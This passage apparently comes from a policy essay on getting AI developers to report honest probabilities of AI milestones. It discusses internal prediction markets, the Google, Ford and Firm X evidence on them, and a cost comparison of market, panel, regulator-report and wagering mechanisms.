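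### A market inside each developer

Before a developer can report a probability, it has to settle on one. The people who train its models, test them and plan its computing know different things, and they may not want to contradict an optimistic executive. An internal prediction market lets them express their views by trading.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at three companies in *Corporate Prediction Markets: Evidence from Google, Ford, and Firm X*. Google employees traded with one another in a play currency that they could exchange for raffle tickets, betting on questions such as product demand and whether projects would finish on time. Ford's markets included forecasts of weekly car sales, and those at Firm X, an anonymous producer of basic materials, included forecasts of commodity prices. At Ford and Firm X, employees traded with an automated market maker,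 which helps when there are too few traders to match every bet.

The markets had few traders, weak incentives and participants with an interest in the outcome, yet at all three firms they were more accurate than the company's own experts. The largest improvement was a 25 percent reduction in mean squared error, which makes a typical error about 13 percent smaller. This is encouraging for a developer that wants to combine what its staff know. But traders can learn from their mistakes when they forecast sales and deadlines, which recur often, and this is harder with rare AI milestones.

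Google's markets were also too optimistic, overpricing outcomes that would be good for the company. An earlier study of the same markets, by Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009), found that new employees were more optimistic than others and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. AI developers have hired quickly and often pay staff partly in shares, so they should expect the same problem. The bias shrank over time at Google, where experienced and successful traders bet against it.

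To turn such a market into a report, A could use the pool's exact question, admit only staff already cleared to see the relevant results, and give them play money and modest prizes. It would then average the price over the last week, so that one late trade couldn't move the result much, and correct for past bias. If events priced at about 0.85 had happened 80 percent of the time, A would report 0.8 when the price was 0.85. The correction would be rough at first, and A might have to estimate it from smaller questions, such as whether a training run would meet its target.

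Every trader would see a price close to the company's report, which would add to the risk of leaks and outside bets. A could reduce this risk by collecting sealed forecasts from the same people and averaging them, but the forecasters would then not learn from the price.

The market shows management what employees believe, but executives who see a price of 0.8 could still report 0.5 to outsiders. An auditor who compared the market price with the report could then show that the company had submitted a number its own staff didn't believe, which is otherwise almost impossible to prove. Developers might avoid running a market for that reason, so a regulator that wanted a record of the prices would probably have to require one.

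### Comparing the methods with wagers

| Method | What discourages a false forecast | Who could learn a developer's view | Main cost | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagering pool | An average loss of $67,000 for A if it misreports by 0.1 | The operator, and rivals if they see the pooled forecast or single payments | About $1.1 million in lost returns on $30 million held for a year | High if rivals see the results |
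| Confidential report to a regulator | Possible fines, but false beliefs are hard to prove | The regulator | Staff time | Low if companies report separately |
| Expert panel | Small prizes and personal reputation | The organisers, who see individuals' opinions | About $870,000 a year in basic payments, plus prizes and staff | Low while members use public information |
| Internal market | Prizes for employees, but nothing that binds executives | Cleared employees | Small prizes and staff time | Low until the company shares the result with rivals |

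(The figure for lost returns assumes that the developers discount future money at 8 percent a year and the operator's account pays 4 percent.)

Wagering is the only method here that charges the company itself for a false forecast. The charge is too small to matter when a pause would cost a developer $1 billion, so wagering has the greatest advantage for milestones that regulators and investors are unlikely to act on.

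Most of the legal risk comes from making developers bet against one another, so a sponsor could avoid it by betting against each developer separately. Suppose a government institute forecasts 0.5 and offers each developer $6.67 million for every point by which its Brier score exceeds the institute's, while collecting at the same rate if the developer does worse. A misreport of 0.1 would still cost the developer $67,000 on average. Suppose also that A, B and C believe the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and report them truthfully. A would win $1.40 million if AI reached the milestone and lose $2.60 million if it didn't, whatever B and C had reported, so A could not infer their forecasts from its payment. The institute would no longer be neutral, and it could lose money. Together, the three developers would expect to win about $0.87 million from it, almost exactly a year of basic payments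 to the expert panel.
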